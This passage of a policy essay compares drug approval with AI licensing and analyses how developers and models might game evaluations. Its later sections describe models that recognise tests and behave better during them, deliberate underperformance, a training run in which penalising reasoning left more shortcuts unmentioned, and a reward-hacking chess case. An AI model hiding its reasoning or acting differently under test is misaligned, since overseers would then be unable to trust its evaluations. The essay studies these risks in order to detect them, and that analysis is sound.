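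The most striking evidence that registration matters comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which covers 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government agency. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of 25 (8%) from 2000 on. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, were registered in advance.

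Kaplan and Irvin suggest that earlier researchers could measure many outcomes and then feature whichever came out best. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some heart-related outcome other than the main one improved significantly. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, almost half the later trials might have looked successful, close to the earlier rate.

But anything else that changed around 2000, when registration did, could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one rival explanation, that later trials more often tested drugs against effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share using placebos barely changed, from 60% to 64%. They found it harder to rule out that fewer good heart drugs were in development. Patients in later trials were probably also getting better routine care, which leaves a new drug less room to help.

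Studies that compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years avoid confusing the effect of registration with changes over time, and they find much smaller differences. In *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016*, 67% of trials registered in advance had positive results, against 73% of the others. For acupuncture, *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* found significant results in 58% of trials registered in advance and 51% of the rest. Both differences could be due to chance. A weakness of these comparisons is that researchers who chose to register may have differed from those who did not.

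Registration therefore probably explains some, but not most, of the drop in heart trials. It may matter even less for drug applications, because the FDA already had the sponsors' plans. Its main benefit there is that outsiders can now compare those plans with the reported results, which only the FDA could do before.

### What companies tell investors

When the FDA rejects a drug, investors usually hear the reasons from the company. In 2015 Peter Lurie and other FDA staff compared 61 rejection letters, sent between 2008 and 2013, with what the sponsors announced. No sponsor had published its letter. The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015) reports that sponsors issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and that 13 of the releases they did issue matched nothing in the letter.

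The FDA's letters contained 687 separate criticisms, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them (14%), according to RAPS's *FDA researchers make case for more transparency*. The releases mentioned 16% of the criticisms of effectiveness and 15% of those about safety. In 32 cases the FDA wanted a new clinical trial, and 59% of the releases for those cases mentioned it, according to Fierce Biotech's *Turns out drugmakers don't tell the whole truth about FDA rejections*. Most releases also left out findings of higher death rates among treated patients, according to The Rheumatologist.

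The 14% figure probably overstates the concealment, because it gives a minor manufacturing fault the same weight as a finding that the drug does not work, and a short press release cannot list every fault. Lurie told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that the statements companies did make were typically accurate. The study also came from staff at an agency that was considering whether to publish the letters. In *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (2015), the lawyers Karst and Torrente treated the study as part of a campaign to publish them. Leaving out a request for a new trial is harder to excuse, because another trial can delay a drug for years.

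Companies disclose even less when the FDA refuses to consider an application at all. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that applicants made public only 16 of 103 such refusals and 35 of the 644 reasons for them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can treat these gaps as fraud. In 2018 it charged Clovis Oncology, a cancer-drug firm, with misleading investors. Clovis had said in 2015 that its lung cancer drug worked in 60% of patients. That figure included tumours that had shrunk on only one scan, but the FDA wanted shrinkage confirmed by a second scan. The SEC alleged that executives saw the figure fall to 42% and then 28%, and that the company meanwhile raised about $298 million by selling shares. When Clovis disclosed the lower figure in November 2015, its shares fell about 70%. The company paid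 $20 million to settle, without admitting or denying the charges.

In May 2012, FDA staff recommended that AVEO Pharmaceuticals run a second trial of its kidney cancer drug, because patients taking the drug in the first trial seemed to be dying sooner. The SEC alleged that AVEO hid this recommendation from investors while raising $53 million in January 2013. Investors learned of it in April 2013, when the FDA published documents for an advisory committee meeting, and the shares fell by nearly a third in a day. AVEO settled for $4 million in 2016. It later ran another trial, and the FDA approved the drug in 2021.

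Each fine was between 6% and 8% of the money the company had raised, which seems a weak deterrent for a firm that might otherwise have run out of cash. Clovis also agreed to a separate $142 million settlement with shareholders, and both firms lost much of their market value. But these penalties came only because the truth emerged, and a misleading statement about a drug that later succeeded might never have been discovered.

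### Publishing the rejection letters

Since 2025 the FDA has tried to close this gap by publishing the letters itself. In July 2025 it released more than 200 letters from applications submitted between 2020 and 2024. In September it added 89 about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. FDA Law Blog's *Radical Transparency, Act II* notes that one stated aim was to make sure investors get complete information. According to PharmaVoice, the letters soon exposed differences between what Corcept Therapeutics had told investors about its rejected drug for Cushing's syndrome and what the FDA had written.

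The FDA's policy of publishing drug rejection letters has been unstable. A law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned the agency to involve sponsors more and to remove all confidential information, and the FDA stopped publishing the letters in April 2026. It resumed on July 10 with 14 letters (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*, 2026), but by November it seemed to have paused again (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026).

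RAPS's *Expert* quotes Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, who argues that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations. The agency has proposed a rule that would give it clearer authority to publish them. The work of removing trade secrets from each letter is another obstacle. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* recalls that Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner who favoured publication, later said the problem "was never industry objections; it was FDA resources".

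### Approval as motive and as check

An approval requirement gives companies a reason to make their results look better than they are, because so much money depends on them. Dietary supplements need no approval in the United States, so their makers have little reason to run trials, and mainly for that reason have less incentive to misreport them.

Requiring approval also creates records that can expose misleading reporting. Turner could find the missing antidepressant trials only because companies had to give them to the FDA. AVEO's investors learned from the agency's own documents that it had recommended another trial. Without an approval process, outsiders often have only the published account of a trial.

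These records do not become public automatically. The trial registry opened 38 years after the 1962 law on effectiveness, and the FDA kept its rejection letters private for decades. The detailed reviews the agency publishes mostly cover drugs it approved, so studies like Turner's provide little evidence about how companies reported the drugs that failed. An AI licensing law could therefore give companies a motive to report results misleadingly years before anyone outside the regulator could check them.

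### What AI developers choose to publish

AI developers already have a motive to report results selectively, because strong scores attract customers and investors. They decide which evaluations to run, how often to repeat them and which to publish. Clinical trials are hard to hide because they need hospitals, patients and the FDA's permission to begin, but a developer can run an evaluation on its own computers without anyone outside knowing.

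*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows how selective reporting can distort a public ranking. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. The study found that a few developers had tested many private versions of their models there before choosing one to release, and that Meta had tested 27 before launching Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, random variation alone would put the best score about two standard deviations above the true one. The ranking's operators denied that this was unfair and said any developer could submit more models.

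Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers released with their models to 183 outside evaluations. Developers reported little on social effects, and they reported less over time in areas such as bias and environmental impact. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or satisfied a regulator. A developer may never have run the missing tests, so these gaps don't show that developers hid bad results. The interviews do suggest that a legal requirement would lead developers to report more.

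A licence would also raise the reward for selective reporting. Suppose it required that a model comply with no more than 5% of dangerous requests, and the example model's true rate was 6%. On a test of 200 requests, the model would pass by luck about 34% of the time. A developer that ran the test five times, with new requests each time, and submitted only the best run would pass about 88% of the time. A newcomer facing a three-month review while rivals kept advancing would gain $3.5 billion in sales from that pass. A drug sponsor would need to pay for five Phase III trials to do the same, and the FDA and the registry would have a record of them.

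| Act | What can expose it in drugs | Nearest check in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing data | FDA inspectors at trial sites | Outsiders who repeat the test on the released model |
| Changing the analysis afterwards | Trial plans filed in advance | None in general use |
| Leaving out bad results | The FDA's files and the public registry | Outside evaluators, if the developer shows them everything |
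| Telling investors a different story | Rejection letters and the SEC | The SEC, mainly for listed companies |

Anyone can run many evaluations on a released model within days, whereas repeating a drug trial takes years, so false claims about a model's ordinary abilities should come to light quickly. But outsiders cannot repeat tests on an internal model or on a version with its safeguards removed, and the most important safety tests often use these models.

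*Certified Safe* is the closest proposal to a trial registry, because the developer would plan its experiments before running them. The outside evaluators in Anthropic's June framework would see more than the public does, much as the FDA sees more than a journal does. Under the government's current voluntary scheme, officials use secret tests, so the public cannot compare their results with a developer's claims.

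The drug evidence suggests that selective reporting would be worst among small developers with one model and little reputation to protect. Size may predict this less well in AI, because some of the largest developers still depend on outside money. But OpenAI's admission about GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a large developer will sometimes publish bad news.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators learn much of what they know from a developer's staff, so the rules on what staff may tell them matter. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026).

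The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

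The public record does not show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to control sensitive information, such as details that would help someone steal a model, and an employee can break a sensible rule for honest reasons. The Associated Press report contains no claim that OpenAI published a false result, so the case is not evidence of misreporting.

An AI evaluator depends on the developer's goodwill. The law requires a drug sponsor to send its trial results to the FDA, so the sponsor cannot treat its application as a leak. METR has no legal right to OpenAI's results. If a developer's staff are unsure which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, they will probably say less, especially about results the company would rather not publish.

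## Detecting gamed tests and avoided rules

A sponsor can report every result accurately and still win approval for a drug that does little for patients if the trial measured the wrong thing. Comparing the trial's plan with its published report will not reveal this, because the two agree. Firms can also avoid a test by changing a product so that the approval requirement no longer covers it. To detect either problem, an analyst has to look at what happens after approval and at which products firms choose to make.

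### When a surrogate misleads

People with high blood pressure have more strokes, but that alone doesn't make blood pressure a valid surrogate endpoint for a new drug. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set a stricter condition, that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to happen through the surrogate. If a blood-pressure drug meets this condition, patients who end up with the same blood pressure should have the same risk of stroke whether they took the drug or a placebo.

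Some drugs fail because they change the surrogate measure without treating the disease, as a painkiller can lower a fever without curing the infection. Others help patients by improving the surrogate but harm them in another way. Suppose a drug prevents 20 fatal strokes among 10,000 patients by lowering their blood pressure, but also strains the heart and causes 25 fatal heart attacks. It would cause five more deaths than it prevented, yet a trial that measured only blood pressure would be a clear success.

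Some drugs have improved the measure they targeted while increasing deaths. Heart attack survivors with extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The government-funded Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats had already responded to treatment. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Torcetrapib, the Pfizer drug whose failure set off a hurried search for deals, raised "good" cholesterol by about 72%, but patients who took it were 58% more likely to die.

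Nobody can rule out every other route by which a drug might act, so researchers collect many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and check whether the drugs that moved the surrogate most also helped patients most. Blood pressure does well on this check, and so does the amount of virus in the blood of people with HIV. Tumour measurements do worse. In 2015 Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed 65 published correlations between a tumour-based surrogate and survival. About half were weak, and fewer than a quarter were strong.

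### Accelerated approval

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, when AIDS patients were dying before ordinary trials could finish. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* explains that a drug for a serious condition without good treatments can win approval on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The sponsor must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. The first trials are often small and have no control group.

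For cancer drugs, the usual surrogate is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. According to *Overcoming the challenges of drug development in platinum-resistant ovarian cancer*, it is the most common because a sponsor can measure it in a trial without a control group. Measuring survival takes more patients and more time, which is also why surrogates draw money towards some cancers.

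Once the drug is on sale, the sponsor has little reason to hurry the confirmatory trial. If a drug earns $200 million a year and a failed trial would end its sales, each year of delay is worth $200 million to the sponsor. Nearly half of the uses approved between 1992 and 2020 lacked a completed confirmatory trial. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 because its maker contested the withdrawal.

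Several studies have measured how many cancer drugs approved this way were later shown to benefit patients. Bishal Gyawali and colleagues (2019) examined 93 uses that the FDA approved between 1992 and 2017, counting a drug once for each cancer it treats. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival in 19 of them. In another 19, the trials showed improvement only in the same surrogate used for approval, and in 20 they showed improvement in a different surrogate. Ian Liu and colleagues (2024) looked at 46 uses that had been on the market for more than five years, and also counted better quality of life as a benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers approvals up to 2022 and leaves withdrawn uses out of its main count.

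| Study | What it counted | Share with a proven benefit | What it accepted as a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyawali and colleagues | 93 uses approved 1992–2017 | 20% | Longer survival |
| Liu and colleagues | 46 uses approved 2013–2017 | 43% | Longer survival or better quality of life |
| *Factors in Time to Full Approval* | 102 confirmatory trials, 1992–2022 | 33% | Longer survival |

The rates differ mainly because the studies counted different things. Gyawali's 20% is a low estimate because some of the trials had not finished. The 33% overstates the drugs' success because it leaves out those that sponsors or the FDA withdrew. By every count, most of these drugs have not been shown to help patients live longer.

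A drug may still help patients even if its trial shows no survival gain, because patients in the control group often switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which shrinks the difference between the groups. For ovarian cancers where patients usually live more than 18 months after the tumour starts growing again, specialists prefer to measure how long the tumour stays under control, because later treatments make the drug's effect on survival harder to detect. Quality of life should be a fairer test in such cases, but only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials reported it, and 14 of those found an improvement.

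The FDA's follow-up was also lenient. In Liu's study, 29 of the 46 uses won full approval but only 20 showed a benefit to patients, so at least nine won it without showing one. *Value-Based Care in Systemic Therapy* therefore argues that regulators should set a higher bar. Other health systems had to decide with even less evidence. According to *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs*, nine of these cancer uses had shown a survival gain when England's cost-effectiveness agency reviewed 52 of them.

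Trials that found a survival gain led to full approval after a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for those that did not. Positive results come earlier partly because a large benefit shows up sooner in the data and partly because sponsors hurry to report it. An overdue trial is therefore mild evidence of a weak drug, even before the results are known.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a drug's confirmatory trial be under way before approval. Sponsors must now report on progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. The studies above mostly cover drugs approved before the reform, so they cannot show whether it worked. The time from approval to withdrawal had already fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6 years over the period that Liu and colleagues studied.

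### The aducanumab decision

Aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, is an example of a regulator turning to a surrogate after direct evidence disappointed. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen ran two identical Phase III trials that measured the outcome that mattered, the decline in patients' memory and daily abilities. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Fuller data later showed a 22% slower decline at the high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other.

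In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven members voted no and one was uncertain. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval anyway, because it judged that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help. It had not asked the committee about that argument, and three members then resigned.

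Biogen priced Aduhelm, its Alzheimer's drug, at $56,000 a year and had until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial. About 40% of patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, most without symptoms. Medicare then agreed to pay only for patients in clinical trials, which left the drug with almost no sales. In January 2024, Biogen abandoned the drug and stopped the confirmatory trial before it could show whether the drug worked.

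Amyloid clearance may have some value as a surrogate. Lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial and won full approval in 2023. But even a useful surrogate is much weaker evidence once two large trials have measured the outcome directly and disagreed. Medicare, as the buyer, limited the damage by making its own judgement. A licensed AI model would usually have no equivalent check, because most customers could not run their own evaluations and would treat the licence as proof.

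### Easy comparisons

Even a trial with the right endpoint can make a drug look better than it is if the sponsor compares it with a weak alternative. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed 33 company-funded trials that compared one newer antipsychotic drug with another. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of them. Among three of the drugs, the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, which cannot reflect their real order. Sponsors could get such results by giving the competing drug at a poor dose, or by enrolling patients who had already done badly on it. Talal Hilal and colleagues (2019) found that 17% of the randomised trials behind recent cancer approvals gave the control group less than the best available treatment.

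Sponsors also choose who takes part in their trials. In a 1999 study of American cancer trials, people aged 65 and over made up 25% of participants but 63% of cancer patients. A drug that younger, fitter patients tolerate well may do more harm than good in the older people who make up most of its users. A reviewer can detect this by comparing the trial's patients with those on doctors' lists, and can also check the control treatment against the guidelines in force when the trial began.

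An AI developer has more control over the comparison than a drug sponsor does. When a high score is good, it can test its own model with plenty of computing time and a rival's with little. In tests of dangerous abilities, a low score is good, so a developer may be tempted to test half-heartedly, for example by giving the model few tools or too little time. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation, the developers' term for trying to draw out a model's full ability. A regulator that reads only the final score cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a poor test.

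### Staying outside the rule

A firm that finds a test too expensive can design a product that does not need it. *Navigating Medical Device Certification* (Baines, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 22 people about device rules in Britain and the European Union, including nine founders or staff of small firms, five consultants and three certifiers. The European rules had moved much medical software out of Class I, where makers mostly certify their own products, into classes that need an outside review. Estimates of the cost ranged from £20,000 to more than £500,000.

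One small firm told the interviewers that it was keeping its product in Class I "on purpose". A consultant said clients quite often changed a product's features or stated purpose to stay outside the rules, which left a "less feature rich product". An investor saw an advantage in vague definitions because they let you "build your own story that it's a class I device". The investor also no longer funded devices in the strictest class.

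Interviews with 22 volunteers can show how firms avoid a rule but not how many do. Azamatov and colleagues found faster growth among lightly regulated products in Europe, which is consistent with avoidance but also with ordinary demand for wearables. A better measure would compare the features of health apps before and after the software rules took effect, using apps sold only in the United States as a control.

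Avoiding a rule sometimes serves its purpose. An app that records blood sugar but no longer suggests an insulin dose cannot suggest a wrong one. The rule fails when only the product's description changes, because patients then use it as before and nobody has reviewed it. An AI developer could do the same by forbidding medical or security work in its terms of service while knowing that customers use the model for both. Anyone checking for this should look at what customers do with the model.

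### Computation as a threshold

A computation threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it, and they have ways to do so that drug companies lack. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations. A developer could use 5 × 10^25 operations to train a large model for internal use, then use 5 × 10^24 to train a smaller one on the large model's answers. The smaller model would keep much of the large model's ability and would not need a licence, unless the law also counted the computation used to train the large model.

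Thresholds can also fail when no one is trying to avoid them. California's 2025 law on frontier models drew its line at 10^26 training operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year fell below that figure, some of them far below, and that they included models that advanced the frontier (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Outsiders had generally assumed that these models used far more operations, so a regulator without access to the developer's records would have misjudged which ones the law covered.

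Kaplan attributes this to better training methods, and there is no evidence that Anthropic was trying to stay under a limit. One way to tell efficiency from avoidance is to count models by the computation they used. If developers were avoiding a threshold, models would cluster just under it and leave a gap just above, as purchases of overlapping drug firms clustered below the price that triggered a report to the FTC. More efficient training would instead spread models out below the threshold.

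### The perplexity yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which tracks ability more closely. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Developers more often quote the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Eight days later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

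Perplexity is a surrogate endpoint for ability, and it can fail in the way Prentice described. Developers measure it after pretraining, when a model has learned from a large body of text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and can add a great deal of ability that perplexity does not reflect. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Faisal's account gives the figures he used, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

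| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also argues that the number is easy to game. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article from 凤凰网, explains that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, with almost no downside. A limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to the same report, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

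Kaplan works for Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and the capability scores are Anthropic's own. But the loss figures are OpenAI's, and other readers noticed the same weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He adds that developers' numbers are hard to compare because they split text into different units and use different data. He still thinks the measure is useful.

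Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same of closed models, but if it held for them, capping perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. The effect might be smaller, because developers would put the money they saved into other methods.

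Pachocki proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements. Kaplan's alternative would track a model's ability after all training is complete, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also proposes tracking the share of development work that AI does. Gaming several measures at once is harder than gaming one, provided that improving one score does not automatically improve the others.

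### Trying again until the model passes

A developer that repeats a cheap evaluation and submits only the best run gains more with every extra try. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models. If each attempt is independent, the chance that an unsafe model passes at least once in *n* tries is:

*Chance of at least one pass = 1 − 0.95ⁿ*

| Independent tries | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|
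| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

For the developer of the example model, ten tries instead of one would raise the chance of passing from 5% to 40%. If a pass is worth $3.5 billion to a newcomer in a three-month review, that increase is worth about $1.2 billion, while ten evaluations at $1 million each would cost $10 million.

Real attempts are seldom independent. If the same unsafe model retakes the same test, it will mostly fail on the same questions, so the chance of a lucky pass rises more slowly than in the table. But the developer can use each failure to decide what to change in the model before the next attempt. This makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the first, without necessarily making the model safer.

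The regulator can also repeat tests cheaply, which the FDA cannot. If it required a model to pass three new, independent tests, an unsafe model with a 5% chance of passing each would get through about once in 8,000 attempts. A safe model with a 95% chance of passing each would get through 86% of the time, so requiring more passes also means refusing more safe models. The protection disappears if developers can retake all three tests as often as they like, so the regulator needs a complete count of attempts.

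### Tuning a model to the test

Developers can also raise a model's test score by training it on questions that resemble those in the test, without making it any better at the work the test is meant to measure. To look for this, researchers write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compare the model's scores on the two sets. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI did this with a popular set of school mathematics problems. Several models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. The check takes few resources, and it works as long as nobody outside the evaluating body has seen the new questions.

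An average score can also hide how often a model fails. *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026 by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tests models on 544 questions that people find easy but that some model had already got wrong. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model got it and its close variants right on every try.

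Chance alone could produce a fall of that size. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, would answer all five versions of a question correctly only 86% of the time. For safety, it hardly matters whether the errors are random. A model that refuses a dangerous request 97 times out of 100 will comply with a user who asks often enough, just as an unsafe model can pass a test that its developer repeats often enough.

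### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a tumour in a drug trial, some AI models can tell a test from ordinary use and may behave better during the test. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on this possibility and on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of biological and chemical risks.

The closest precedent is Volkswagen, which until 2015 sold diesel cars, about 11 million worldwide, with software that recognised an official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, but a model might learn in training to behave differently when tested, even if nobody intended it. Questioning the developer's staff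 would therefore not be enough, and an evaluator has to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can read it for signs of cheating. Google's report describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. In the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with cheating became 61% rarer over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

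If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, became 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. An evaluator who relied on the written reasoning would have seen improvement while hidden cheating roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about the same, which suggests the penalty was the cause. This was a single small run, and no released model came from it. Google gave it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

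The result affects how to interpret reports that cheating has declined. On December 6, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is a real gain if researchers measured cheating by what the models did, but it would mean much less if they had counted only the cheating that models admitted.

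Some apparent cheating is a disagreement about what the rules allow. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to show its ability at chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as only the model's own reasoning, it stopped using the program in all five attempts, and lost. The test is small, but it suggests that a regulator should write down what counts as a fair attempt before accusing anyone of gaming.

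### What to expect from AI developers

Developers avoiding the scope of the rules is the effect most likely to recur under AI licensing, because they can often keep a model under a computation threshold with little loss of ability. Repeated attempts at a test are nearly as likely, unless the regulator runs the tests itself or records every attempt. Both result from ordinary incentives and don't require dishonesty.

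The surrogate problem is likely to be worse for AI than for drugs, although harder to see. Researchers could check that blood pressure predicts strokes because millions of people have strokes. Nobody can collect dozens of AI disasters and check which evaluation scores predicted them. Evaluations of everyday failures, such as bad medical advice, are easier to validate because developers and hospitals can count the errors afterwards. For rare catastrophes, a regulator will have to rely on arguments about why a test should predict harm, roughly as the FDA did with amyloid.

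Late confirmatory evidence would also be a problem in AI licensing, but in a different form. A drug sponsor that delays its trial by three years keeps selling the same drug. The example AI model would be obsolete after ten months. Its developer could promise a one-year study of the model's effects, retire the model before the study ended, and release the next one on the same promise.

| Warning sign | How to check | Innocent explanation |
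|---|---|---|
| Many models just under a threshold, few just above | Count models by computation or score | A common size of computing cluster |
| High score on known questions, lower on new ones | Write new questions of equal difficulty | The new questions are harder |
| Better test scores, but as many incidents | Compare incidents per user across versions | Better reporting of incidents |
| Fewer admissions of cheating, but no fewer shortcuts | Examine the finished work, not the reasoning | A change in how the model writes |
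| A follow-up study is overdue | Compare the due date with progress reports | Too few qualified evaluators |
| A feature absent at review and present soon after | Test the product again a few months later | Ordinary updates |

Each innocent explanation is common enough that one sign should prompt a closer look, not a penalty. Comparing incidents with scores is the most informative because it is the closest thing AI has to a confirmatory trial. For this comparison to work, developers must report incidents the same way for every model and say how many people used each one. California, New York and Illinois already require incident reports, but a count without the number of users cannot show whether a newer model is safer.

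## Choosing the terms of a licence

Lawmakers who decide to license AI models have to settle how hard the tests are, how long they take, who runs them and what the regulator can do after release. These terms greatly affect the cost. For the example model, a one-month review that also delays every rival costs the developer $58 million. A three-month review that doesn't delay rivals costs $1.5 billion, about 26 times as much.

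### A pass mark that keeps bad products away

Every test lets some bad products through by luck. Drug regulators mostly limit this by convention, so that a trial of a useless drug gives a falsely favourable result no more than 2.5% of the time. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, works out the limit from the money at stake instead. A sponsor usually knows more about its drug than the regulator does, and an expensive trial can make the sponsor act on that knowledge. If the drug is useless, applying pays only when:

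*False-pass rate × profit from approval > cost of the trial*

A regulator can deter companies from testing drugs they know are useless by limiting the chance that a useless drug passes. That chance should be no higher than the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. With a $50 million trial and a $1 billion profit, the limit is 5%. Tetenov puts the limit at about 15% for an average Phase III trial.

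*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a limit that is too loose. A trial costs $10 million, and 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones pass it. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that tests a useless drug loses $5 million on average, so it does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average, so it applies. If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless.

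They also apply the rule to simplified versions of the FDA's standards, assuming Phase III costs $50 million in total. If a drug must succeed in two trials, a sponsor with a useless drug loses money on average, even if approval is worth $10 billion. If success in either of two trials is enough, roughly as with aducanumab, the same sponsor gains $444 million on average.

The FDA's new one-trial default therefore weakens this deterrent. Prasad and Makary accept that an inert drug passes two trials about 6 times in 10,000 and a single trial 250 times in 10,000. If each trial costs $50 million, requiring two deters companies from testing a useless drug unless approval is worth more than $160 billion. With one trial, that threshold falls to $2 billion. Prasad and Makary reply that companies now understand how their drugs work and rarely test inert ones. Bates and colleagues are less sure, because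 companies have a huge stock of abandoned drug candidates to try. The strength of the deterrent also depends on how strong a result the FDA demands from the one trial. From 2012 to 2016, every drug approved on a single trial, outside cancer and rare diseases, had a p-value below 0.005. If the FDA kept to that level, the threshold for a $50 million trial would be $20 billion.

AI evaluations cost much less than drug trials, so they need a much stricter pass mark. The table assumes a $5 million evaluation. The developer in the example has already spent $2 billion on its model before the test, so that cost no longer deters it from gambling on the test. The last two rows count the sales that remain after a three-month review, during which rivals keep advancing.

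| Product | Cost of test | Gain from passing | Highest false-pass rate that deters a bad product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% |
| AI model with the same profit | $5 million | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| Example model, developer with an older model | $5 million | $1.4 billion | 0.36% |
| Example model, newcomer | $5 million | $3.5 billion | 0.14% |

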